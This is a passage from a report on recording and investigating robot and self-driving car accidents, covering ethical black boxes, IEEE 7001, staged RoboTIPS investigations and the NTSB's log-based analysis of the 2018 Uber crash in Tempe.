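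A neural network has no explicit rule that can be cited to explain a decision. Winfield and Jirotka wrote in 2018 that it was nearly impossible to examine a trained network and find out why it made a particular decision, and suggested that designers could avoid the problem by not using neural networks. Few makers of care robots would accept that now, since robots depend on neural networks to recognise people and understand speech.

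The recorder could store the network's output. Suppose the network scores "asleep" at 0.55, "fallen" at 0.41 and everything else at 0.04, and a written rule tells the robot to call for help when "fallen" exceeds 0.5. The reason field could read "fallen 0.41, threshold 0.50". This is accurate and much more useful than "user asleep", because investigators can see that a threshold of 0.4 would have triggered the call. But they still cannot tell why the network scored "fallen" at 0.41 when a woman was on the floor.

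A designer could instead have software write an explanation, such as "user lying still under blanket". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* calls such an explanation "a partially inaccurate simplification or a complete lie", because a complex network may weigh a million features of its input while a readable explanation mentions only a few. That goes too far, since a simplification that names the feature that mattered most would help an investigator. But the investigator could not tell from the explanation alone whether it names that feature.

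Investigators can test such an explanation by running the network again on the stored picture, then digitally removing the blanket and checking whether the label changes. For this they need the same picture and the same version of the network, and the draft is not well suited to providing either. The recorder it describes stores compressed pictures at fixed intervals, so the one that led to the decision may be missing or slightly altered. If the robot keeps learning, its network may also have changed since the accident. A standard for robots that use neural networks should therefore probably require the recorder to save the exact input behind each important decision and identify the version of the network that processed it.

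### Transparency under IEEE 7001

Winfield chaired the group that wrote a broader standard on the transparency of autonomous systems for the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes technical standards. The standard, IEEE 7001-2021, was approved in December 2021 and published the following March (IEEE, 2022). It sets levels of transparency separately for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.

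Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, set out the levels for accident investigators as they stood in the draft, in a shortened version for robots:

| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that captures and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
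| 3 | As level 2, in an existing open or industry standard, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, with tools that help investigators visualise the log |

In 2021 no general logging standard for robots existed, so most robots could not have reached level 3 of IEEE 7001. The EBB draft fills this gap. A robot that follows the draft and logs its decisions could plausibly reach level 3 if the reason field is empty and level 4 if it is filled in. But IEEE 7001 does not specify how to build the recorder or how to judge whether a reason is true.

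Winfield and colleagues use two invented products to show how a designer might choose a level. One is a teddy bear that has cameras for eyes and chats with children over the internet. A risk assessment found that it logged nothing, which would make accidents almost impossible to investigate, so they assume its makers add a level 2 recorder. The other, a vacuum cleaner for hospitals and care homes, gets a level 3 recorder. They consider levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because it has few behaviours and does not learn. This is sensible for a vacuum cleaner, but robots that learn need level 4 most, and the reasons for their decisions are the hardest to record.

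A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of the five groups. A user manual is enough to reach level 1 for users, so a robot with no recorder could comply. Winfield and colleagues recognise this, and say that a claim of compliance would be misleading without the level for each group. IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that investigators need to trace the internal processes that led to an accident. Only levels 3 and above are of much use for this, because levels 1 and 2 do not require the robot to log any decisions.

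### Recording people at home

Winkle and colleagues expected the EBB in a care robot to hold video, voice recordings, readings from smart-home sensors and the robot's estimate of the user's condition. Pilots object to cockpit recordings, but they leave the cockpit at the end of a shift, while an elderly woman with a care robot would live with its recorder day and night. It might record her undressed, ill or talking to her doctor, and her visitors may not know it is recording them.

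People interviewed about home robots have raised these concerns. In *Is it always watching?* (2025), one participant asked how much privacy people give up just by being near the robot, and another worried more because it could move around the home. Some disliked the idea of a robot collecting their data but thought it was inevitable, which is a poor form of consent. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support wellbeing, pointed out that the data would include health information and personal stories. Some wanted limits on what the robot could collect or store long-term. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) adds that domestic abusers could misuse a robot in the home. An EBB could make this worse, because an abuser able to read it could look through days of records about a partner.

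Supporters of the recorder can reply that a robot with a camera already sees all this and that the recorder soon overwrites it. Overwriting helps, but a robot that discards a picture immediately after processing it is much less intrusive than one that keeps it for 12 days. A shorter loop protects privacy better, but it may erase the record of an accident before anyone notices. One day would cover most accidents that someone notices quickly, while a longer loop would also cover accidents to people who live alone and have few visitors, who may be the most likely to own a care robot.

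Another reply is to record less. The hospital vacuum cleaner in Winfield and colleagues' example logs no personal data, and a record of its wheel movements and decisions would probably explain most of its accidents. This works less well for a care robot. If the recorder kept the label "asleep" but not the picture, investigators could not tell whether the woman looked asleep or the network had made an obvious mistake. The pictures are the most intrusive part of the log, but often the only independent check on the robot's classification.

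Designers can also give people more control. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) tested a robot that reminds families of their routines. The robot took a limited number of photos, processed images locally where possible, and had privacy switches. Some participants still found it intrusive, and the paper suggests letting families inspect the data the robot captured. A privacy switch would suit an EBB if the log recorded when someone used it, so that investigators could distinguish a deliberate gap from a fault. However, an accident in the bathroom, where people often fall, might go unrecorded.

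Using the EBB to improve the robot is the part of the proposal that is hardest to defend on privacy grounds. A family might accept a sealed record that investigators open only after an accident, but it has much less reason to accept one that the manufacturer routinely reads to find faults. Pilots similarly fear that their employers will routinely read their recordings. Aviation law restricts who may hear a cockpit recording, but the draft EBB standard covers only data and format, not access. A separate log for engineers, without pictures or sound, would serve most of their purposes and leave the accident record sealed.

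These questions are still open. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* called in 2017 for research on what an EBB must record, how often, over what period, and how to keep the data private. *Beyond Tasks*, a September 2026 paper on robots designed to behave like companion animals, still listed as research questions what data a home robot should collect and how long it should keep the data.

### Adoption since 2022

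There is little sign that manufacturers have adopted the EBB. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, reviewed 274 academic and industry sources for practical ways to build AI responsibly, and included the EBB among their recommended designs. They named commercial products for many of the other designs, but the only project they named for the EBB was RoboTIPS, which Winfield and Jirotka led themselves. Lu and colleagues also left open what the recorder should store and where.

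Winfield promised further versions of the draft, but none seems to have followed. The RoboTIPS researchers presented the draft to British parliamentarians and robotics experts at a roundtable. They have also kept using the recorder in research, including a mock accident staged with volunteers and described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024). IEEE 7001 remains an active standard, but it is voluntary and its working group has no current projects. No government appears to require home robots to have an EBB or to meet a particular level of transparency for investigators.

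Stanford HAI's *Should self driving cars and care bots all come black box recorders* describes a proposal by some researchers to put recorders in drones, robot lawnmowers and medical devices that use AI, as well as in cars. If a recreational drone cut a power line and killed someone, investigators would currently have no recorder to consult.

Local governments have started to consider rules for robots. On 11 August 2026, the supervisors of San Mateo County, California, unanimously approved a resolution to regulate commercial humanoid robots. The requirements include permits and an emergency kill switch, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution* (2026). A bystander could use the switch to stop a robot that was hurting someone, but investigators would still need a record of the robot's sensor data and decisions to find out why it caused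 the harm.

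## Staged robot accidents investigated with an ethical black box

To find out whether an EBB helps investigators, the RoboTIPS project staged robot accidents with volunteers and asked other volunteers to investigate them. The actors played the victim, the witnesses, and people such as managers or the manufacturer's representative. Only the actor playing the victim knew the whole plot. The others knew their own roles and improvised their lines. At the moment of the accident, a stage manager stopped the action and helped the victim into the position the accident would have left them in, so nobody had to get hurt.

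The investigators arrive after the staged accident, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspect the scene, interview the people and read the recorder's log. Winfield and colleagues argue that the investigation is real even though the accident is simulated, because it follows the same process and uses the same kinds of evidence as an inquiry into an actual accident. They accept that an actual inquiry would take weeks or months and need more than two people.

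### Rose's fall on paper

In 2020, before staging any accidents, Winfield and colleagues worked through the story of the collapsed woman, whom they named Rose, and her care robot on paper. The exercise explains how they expect investigators to combine a log with testimony, but it is not evidence that the recorder works, because they invented both the accident and the findings.

| Source | Evidence |
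|---|---|
| Rose | She climbed on a chair to reach a high cupboard and slipped; she remembers nothing after that |
| Neighbour | She does not recall seeing the robot |
| Paramedics | The robot was moving about aimlessly; Rose was too weak for it to hear her from more than two metres away |
| Cleaner | She wipes the robot all over with disinfectant, as the retirement complex requires |
| Early interviews | Rose had not put on her fall-alert bracelet that day |
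| Robot's log | The robot kept losing its connection to the home's central hub; its camera and other sensors produced faulty data; it asked aloud for help with the connection; it did not register the fall |

The log contains the faulty sensor data but not the cause. The cleaner noticed nothing wrong with the robot, but her routine suggests that disinfectant had damaged the sensors. Winfield and colleagues call this almost certain, although in a real case the sensors would have to be tested. They also say that the robot was offline when Rose fell, but the log has no entry for the fall, and the paper does not explain how investigators learned when it happened.

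The next step is why-because analysis, a method that Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed for accidents involving both people and machines. Investigators start from the accident and ask why it happened, then ask the same about each answer. They draw the results as a graph of causes and effects. The graph can include "unevents", things that should have happened but did not, such as a call for help.

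Investigators check each link with a counterfactual test: *A* is a causal factor in *B* only if *B* would not have happened without *A*. If Rose had not climbed on the chair, she would not have slipped off it, so climbing on the chair passes the test. If the robot had been online, she would still have slipped, so the lost connection was not a cause of the fall, but it was a cause of the robot's failure to report the fall. The graph therefore has these two accidents at the top.

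The conclusion that the robot did not cause Rose's fall depends heavily on her memory, since the log did not record the fall and the robot's navigation data were faulty. Investigators would have found it much harder to clear the robot in Winkle and colleagues' version of the story, in which Rose's legs are bruised.

The robot had four ways to learn that Rose needed help, and all of them failed:

| Route to an alarm | Why it failed |
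|---|---|
| Rose calls out to the robot | It was too far away to hear, probably because it did not know where she was without the hub |
| The robot's own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had damaged them |
| Sensors around the home detect the fall | Their data could not reach the robot without the hub |
| Rose's bracelet alerts the robot | She was not wearing it, and its signal also went through the hub |

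Even if the robot had heard Rose or detected her fall itself, it could not have raised the alarm without the connection. If the only change had been that Rose wore her bracelet, or that the cleaner used plain water, no alarm would have gone out. If the connection had worked, at least one way of raising the alarm would probably have succeeded.

Four alarms that share a connection give much less protection than they seem to. Four independent alarms that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in 10,000 (0.1⁴). But if all four need a connection that is down a tenth of the time, the system fails at least one time in ten, however many alarms the designer adds.

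Winfield and colleagues therefore begin with three recommendations about the connection. The robot should have a backup link over the mobile phone network, it should report connection faults to an engineer instead of to Rose, and the hub should be able to make emergency calls directly by landline. They next recommend more sensitive microphones and a daily reminder about the bracelet. Their last recommendation is to advise the cleaner not to use disinfectant on the robot. This seems aimed at the wrong person, because she was following the complex's infection control rules.

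### What witnesses remember

An experiment suggests that the fictional neighbour who did not notice the robot is realistic. In November 2020, Webb, Dumitru and colleagues asked 22 people to play her in video calls (*Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, 2021). A researcher narrated the story, showed them drawings of Rose's flat and let them decide what to do. Every participant heard at some point that the robot could not connect to the internet.

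Immediately afterwards, the researcher asked the participants to describe everything they had done and seen. Several did not mention the robot talking to them or moving closer, even when the researcher asked specifically about it. The log in the paper exercise contains this information, so a recorder could supply details that witnesses omit.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about real accidents. The participants were at home with their phones and other distractions, the robot was a drawing, and some of them joked about finding someone else to go to bingo with. A neighbour who met a real robot might remember it better, or might remember it worse because she would be frightened for Rose and investigators might not interview her for days.

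### A care robot and a toy dog

RoboTIPS first acted out Rose's accident in April 2022, with a humanoid robot called Pepper. The volunteers were all men, so Rose became Ross. Two Oxford researchers, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, investigated. Winfield wrote on his blog that they correctly deduced the robot's role from its log and testimony that was "not always reliable". He withheld the details so that the project could repeat the scenario with people who did not know the answer.

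The second run took place that July with two investigators, an expert in accident investigation and an expert in robot safety. They also identified the robot's role correctly, according to the project's news page, RoboTIPS (2025). The project promised a full journal report, but its publication list includes no paper devoted to this trial, so readers cannot tell which conclusions came from the log and which the investigators could have reached by interviewing people.

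In June 2023 the project staged an investigation into psychological harm. In the scenario, a young girl had become so attached to her robot dog that the relationship was addictive and stressful, and a software virus had changed the dog's behaviour. For ethical and practical reasons, the researchers acted out only the investigation, not the harm. The investigators found the cause of the dog's misbehaviour from its log and the witnesses. A log could help them work out when the dog began acting differently, but they would need to talk to the girl and her family to learn how it affected her.

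### The exoskeleton trial

The best-documented trial took place on 21 February 2024 (Responsible Technology Institute, *accident investigation*, 2024). RoboTIPS had planned to use a driverless car for its third scenario but instead used an upper-body exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the arms. The exoskeleton, made by Tribonix, weighs 6.2 kg and has motors at the elbows that help the wearer lift up to 6 kg. Sensors measure electrical activity in the biceps and triceps, and the controller uses these readings to determine when to run the motors.

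The recorder stored 12 values once a second: four muscle readings, the two decisions to activate the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. The exoskeleton sent these values to a laptop by Bluetooth, so a power failure in the exoskeleton would not stop the recorder. A loss of power did stop the recorders on the Jeju Air flight.

In the story, Paul wears the exoskeleton to lift boxes onto warehouse shelves while Mike supervises him. They argue and scuffle, and Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him, but Paul denies it. After Mike goes home, Paul ignores advice to take a break and keeps working without waiting for another supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious on the floor.

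As planned, the project team disconnected the exoskeleton's power at a moment when Paul was not moving a box. An unplanned minor fault that day kept the muscle data out of the log.

Winfield and colleagues report that the investigators had high confidence in their explanation of Paul's fall. Every value in the log went to zero when he fell, which the investigators took to mean that the exoskeleton had lost all power. The paper calls this evidence "clear and unambiguous", but it also reports that somebody pointed out in the discussion afterwards that a faulty recorder could equally have produced the zeros. High confidence was still reasonable because witnesses described a stiffness that a faulty recorder would not explain. Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped him raising his hands to protect his face, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the frame was stiff.

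Testimony also helped with the order of events. An object falling from rest through a height *h* takes a time

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. A box falling half a metre onto someone's face takes about a third of a second. With one reading a second, the log might not show whether the power failed before the box fell or when Paul hit the floor and perhaps pulled a cable loose. Paul's account puts the power failure first. He had some reason to blame the machine, since he was breaking the company's safety rules at the time, but nothing the other witnesses described contradicts him.

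The investigators had low confidence in their explanation of the scuffle. Without the muscle readings, they could not determine whether Paul pushed Mike or Mike tripped. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms at the time, which is weak evidence that Paul did not push him.

Those readings might not have settled the question either. Someone can shove with his shoulders or body weight without bending his elbows, and a half-second shove has only an even chance of coinciding with a reading. If the log had shown Paul's triceps tightening, that could have meant he was pushing Mike or bracing himself. In what appears to be an earlier draft of the paper by Winfield and colleagues, the investigators have "reasonable confidence" about the scuffle on the same evidence. The later wording seems more accurate.

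The investigators made four recommendations:

- Co-workers should always keep a minimum safe distance from the wearer.
- A manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be mandatory.
- The exoskeleton should have a fail-safe system so that a power failure cannot freeze it under load.
- An alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

The last of the four recommendations came from the unplanned fault, so the investigation found at least one real weakness. None of the recommendations addresses why the power failed. In the trial somebody had disconnected the power, but investigators of a real accident would have to examine the battery and wiring.

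The two investigators found the log hard to interpret, had no exoskeleton expert on their team, and asked for software that could plot or replay the data. The transparency standard IEEE 7001 requires such tools only at its highest level.

The investigators read the log after the interviews and later thought they should have read it first, because they would have asked more specific questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened. An investigator who saw the zeros first might have stopped asking about Paul's state of mind or the missing supervisor.

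The discussion also produced a proposal for a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. If the heartbeat continued while everything else read zero, investigators would know the robot had power and would look for a fault in the sensors or the recorder. If the heartbeat stopped too, the robot had probably lost power, although a broken Bluetooth link could look the same unless the laptop also logged the link's state.

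### How good the evidence is

Winfield and colleagues conclude that the EBB had a "critical role" in supporting the exoskeleton investigation, but the trial cannot establish this because nobody investigated the same accident without the recorder. Paul's account and the stiff arm already pointed to a power failure. The log was valuable in confirming it, but two investigators with only the interviews might well have reached the same answer with slightly less confidence. The log hardly helped the investigation of the scuffle.

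The number of trials is also very small. RoboTIPS staged one care-robot accident twice and one exoskeleton accident once, and ran one investigation of a toy without staging the accident.

The people who designed the tests were also the recorder's main advocates. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield argued that the law should require a recorder in every robot. He and his colleagues chose what would go wrong in each scenario. For the exoskeleton they chose a total loss of power, which is about the easiest fault to find in a log. They probably did not choose it to make the recorder look good, since power failures are a real hazard in an exoskeleton, but a sceptic would have chosen a fault that was harder to find.

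The investigators were not fully independent of the project either. In 2020 Winkle and colleagues planned to keep project researchers off the investigating team. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, co-wrote that plan and the paper on Rose. RoboTIPS's *publications and useful links* lists both investigators from the first Pepper trial as authors of project papers. Macrae is an expert on accident investigation and did not know the exoskeleton scenario in advance, so this does not invalidate the result. But investigators who had helped develop the method might be more inclined than outsiders to look for answers in the log.

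The trials also did not test the hardest part of the proposal, recording why a robot made a decision. Pepper followed a preset routine, a virus had altered the toy dog, and the exoskeleton lost power, so no investigator had to find out why, for example, a neural network mistook a collapsed woman for a sleeping one.

Winfield and colleagues answer the objection that nobody can repeat such a trial exactly by saying that the same is true of any experiment with real robots and real people. In *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots*, an earlier paper on the project's aims, Webb, Jirotka and colleagues expected a robot's log to differ even between two runs of an identical scenario, because the robot responds to what people do.

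This reply is only partly convincing. Other experiments with people also vary from run to run, and researchers deal with that by using many participants and a comparison group. The RoboTIPS researchers could do the same without staging another accident. They could record the interviews from one trial, give them to 20 pairs of investigators, and give the log to only ten of the pairs. Because they staged the accident, they know its cause and could count how many pairs in each group found it. They would learn how much the log helps and how often it misleads investigators.

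### Who would investigate a real accident

In a 2020 paper, Winfield and colleagues propose a five-person investigation team: an independent lead investigator, an independent expert on how people interact with robots, another on robot hardware and software, a senior manager from the accident site, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer have useful knowledge, but their employers might be at fault. Boeing's engineers had a similar conflict of interest in the USAir 427 investigation, but the NTSB could do its own calculations and reject Boeing's explanation. A robot investigation would need an agency with comparable expertise.

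Britain had no such agency for social robots in 2020. Care home staff could report an accident to the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and social care in England, or to the Health and Safety Executive, which covers workplaces. Winfield and colleagues doubted that either had the expertise to investigate a robot. They wanted these regulators to set up robot accident branches. This seems more practical than a single agency for all robots, because a regulator that already inspects care homes knows how staff clean equipment and respond to alarms. But these branches might not cover a robot bought for a private home.

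Investigators would also have few earlier accidents for comparison. The BEA could compare Air France 447 with 13 similar flights, but robot accidents are poorly recorded even in factories. A search for the word "robot" in the US workplace safety regulator's accident records from 1984 onwards found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal, but another US agency counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 alone. Outside industry, a shopping-mall robot bruised a child's leg, and Winfield and colleagues knew about it only because a newspaper reported it. They considered a register of accidents and near misses even more urgent than new investigation branches.

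Investigators would also have to decide what the log is for. The 2020 paper says an investigation should be separate from assigning blame, as in aviation. But Winkle and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, wrote that the EBB should help establish "accountability and responsibility". The two aims conflict in the exoskeleton story, because if Paul did push Mike on purpose, the log could be evidence of an assault. A real worker in Paul's position might refuse to talk to safety investigators unless the law limited what they could pass on to his employer or the police.

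Where no regulator is responsible, Winfield and colleagues say the only option is to contact the manufacturer, so they want every robot to carry a label with its maker's contact details. The family would then depend on that company to read the log and explain the accident, even if the fault was in its own robot.

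## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: reading a self-driving car's decisions from its logs

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and software. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong. Unlike in the staged robot accidents, investigators had to explain why a machine misread a scene, and the NTSB used the car's log to follow the software step by step. The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

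### From sensors to brakes

The software worked in stages, each passing its result to the next. It first detected objects with radars, cameras and a lidar, a device on the roof that measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.

Next it predicted the object's path from its earlier positions, known as its tracking history, and a goal that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane. The planner then compared the predicted path with the car's own and changed speed or steering if the two crossed.

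The software assigned no goal to objects labeled "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were already in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict their path from their measured speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

This sequence comes from the final report and from NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, part of the investigation's public file:

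| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (by radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other (by lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | Plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
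| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer works; one-second delay starts |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alarm sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |

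The car slowed by about 6 mph in the last few seconds, and its log showed that it was planning to slow down for a turn at the next junction. A recorder that stored only speed and braking could not have shown this plan, and the slowdown could have been mistaken for a weak attempt to brake for Herzberg.

### Why the software kept losing track of her

Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new. This mattered because the software needs at least two positions to calculate a speed:

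*v* = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the object's positions at times *t*₁ and *t*₂. Suppose the lidar finds something 20 feet from the kerb and, a second later, 25 feet from it. The object is crossing the road at 5 feet a second. If the software changes the label at the second reading and drops the first, it has one position and no speed, so it may predict that the object will stay where it is.

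The lost history explains only part of the error. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, which gave the software about a second of new history. It still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane, although Herzberg was walking across the lane. The software seems to have given more weight to the goal that came with the label than to her measured movement. The NTSB notes that the prediction depended on many other factors, and its timeline does not show how much each one affected it.

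The log recorded each label the classifier gave Herzberg but not the reason for it, so the timeline also doesn't explain why the label kept changing. The report says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. But it also says that the software could identify pedestrians elsewhere, and that the crosswalk rule affected the goal the software assigned to a pedestrian. The bicycle at her side may have affected the classification.

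### The delay before braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held back its planned braking for one second, a step Uber called "action suppression", while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator also had a chance to take over during that second, but no alarm signalled that it had begun.

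If the danger remained afterwards, the car braked up to those limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. This rule applied in Herzberg's case, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

Removing the delay alone would have helped very little. If braking builds up at a steady rate *j*, the speed lost after *t* seconds is

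½ × *j* × *t*²

With 1.2 seconds left and the increase in braking limited to 5 m/s³, the car could have slowed by only 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, and would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have let braking reach its maximum of 7 m/s² in about a third of a second and reduced the impact speed to about 27 mph. To avoid hitting her within these limits, the software would have had to recognise the danger sooner.

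### Finding the faulty step

Investigators could identify where the processing went wrong because the modules passed one another results that people can read. The errors were in classification and path prediction rather than late detection, since the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and the software reported no sensor failures. The planner then responded to the false prediction, and the car followed Uber's braking rules as written.

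These findings identified specific faults that Uber could fix. Its later software keeps an object's history when the label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and brakes in an emergency without the delay. Uber also replayed the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that, before impact, this version classified Herzberg correctly with 4.5 seconds left and would have begun braking with more than four seconds left.

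This is good evidence that the new software could handle this crash, but weaker evidence that it was safe in general, since its engineers already knew about the case. The new version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show which change mattered most.

Investigators also depended on Uber for the log. They checked its speeds and movements against data from the Volvo's factory-fitted control modules, and the two matched. Those modules did not record Uber's labels or predictions, so investigators could not check the most important part of the log in the same way.

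### Why Uber chose these rules

The log showed which rules the software followed, but investigators had to ask Uber why it had chosen them. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. That was a reasonable worry, since other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous 18 months. But the delay left the operator as the main protection in an emergency.

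Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming its sensors worked ideally. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

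Uber's decision to leave jaywalking out of the goals its software could assign to pedestrians is harder to defend. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered them during tests. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Why the operator was not watching

The driving log contained almost nothing about the operator except that she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. A camera facing her showed her looking down towards the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted about 5 seconds.

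She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber provided for reporting problems. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Her phone was outside the camera's view, but records from streaming companies showed her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

Investigators also examined whether an attentive operator could have seen Herzberg. The car's forward video looked much darker than the road did to investigators who visited it at night, so her appearing in the video only about two seconds before impact did not show that nobody could have reacted in time. Four days after the crash, police put an officer with a bicycle at the edge of the road under the same lighting, and a colleague in the car could see her from 637 feet before the impact site. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking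 or steering and prevent the crash.

### How the company managed safety

Investigators used interviews, company policies and personnel files to examine how Uber managed safety. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan and no operational safety manager. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two operators to one. It banned handheld phones and repeated the ban on posters near the drivers' lounge. However, it had no record that the operator in the crash had acknowledged the phone policy specifically.

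Uber rarely checked the videos from the inward-facing cameras. It had reason to look more often, because it caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing factors included Uber's risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's oversight of testing. The NTSB described the classification errors in its findings but left them out of its probable-cause statement. That omission is defensible for a test car, because Uber expected its software to make mistakes and was responsible for preventing them from killing anyone. It also means that most of the evidence for the official causes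 came from outside the driving log.

### When one network does the driving

Investigators would have had less to read in the car's logs if Uber had used an end-to-end system, in which one neural network learns to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 2016 network that turned images from a front camera into steering commands. Companies such as Wayve now use end-to-end systems on public streets.

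A recorder in a car with the 2016 design could store the images and the steering commands, but no label or predicted path, because the network did not output either. If such a car had hit Herzberg, investigators could not have told from the log whether the network had missed her, mistaken her for something else or misjudged where she was going. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) makes the same point about testing, where engineers lose the clear interfaces that let them test each module separately.

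Engineers can recover some readable results by training the network to produce extra outputs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes networks that also label regions of the image and estimate depth and motion, and it calls interpretable outputs indispensable for diagnosing failures. Uber's self-driving group proposed an interpretable end-to-end planner. Other systems forecast how nearby road users will move, and one, Alpamayo-R1, writes out its reasoning in words.

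A recorder could store all of this, but an extra output is weaker evidence of why a car acted than a label in Uber's log. In the Tempe car, the prediction module used the label, so a wrong label could produce a wrong predicted path. An end-to-end network may produce its extra outputs on a side branch. The network could then correctly label Herzberg as a pedestrian while the part that chose the car's path relied on other information.

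Some newer networks score many possible paths and choose the best. GTRS, which Motzkus and Bernhard studied, gives each path separate scores for avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights, staying in lane and making progress. These scores are probably the closest equivalent to the intermediate results in Uber's log, because the network uses them to choose a path. Investigators could use them to see whether the network had rated driving straight ahead as safe, but not why it gave that rating.

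To learn why, researchers examine the network's activations. Both papers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express these numbers as features, only a limited number of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people recognise. Motzkus and Bernhard found several features that respond to a car ahead. One of these affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights. Knowing this would help investigators if a car ran a red light on an empty road. They also found that many features may have no clear meaning, so investigators could not expect to interpret every feature.

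Gagvani and colleagues could tell from their network's features whether the car was meant to go straight, left or right, with 98.3% accuracy. The network receives that instruction as an input, which makes the result less impressive. Their work on braking is more relevant to Tempe. They edited images to add a pedestrian or a stop sign, or to turn a green light red, and noted which features changed. They then strengthened those features directly to see whether the planned path involved more braking. The direction of the effect matched in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17, so an investigator could not put much weight on a feature identified this way.

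Storing the activations would be easy by comparison. Just before it proposes paths, this network condenses the scene, the route and the car's recent motion into 384 numbers. Saving these numbers ten times a second, at two bytes each, would take about 28 MB an hour.

If the recorder kept the exact inputs, investigators could also replay them through the network to recompute its activations, or edit the images as in the test with the care robot's blanket. In a case like Herzberg's, they could remove the bicycle or add a crosswalk under her feet and see whether the network planned to brake, although a flaw in the edited image could also change the result.

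## Tesla in Key Largo and Cruise in San Francisco: who holds a car's records

The NTSB could reconstruct what Uber's software did in the Tempe crash because Uber supplied the car's log and explained it. Few people investigating a car crash get that much help. Police officers, injured people and their lawyers usually start with the data the law requires a car to record, and have to ask the manufacturer for the rest.

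### What American cars record

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder (EDR), normally inside the computer that fires the airbags. US law does not require one, but a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulation, Part 563, sets the data format for those that manufacturers choose to fit in cars and other light vehicles.

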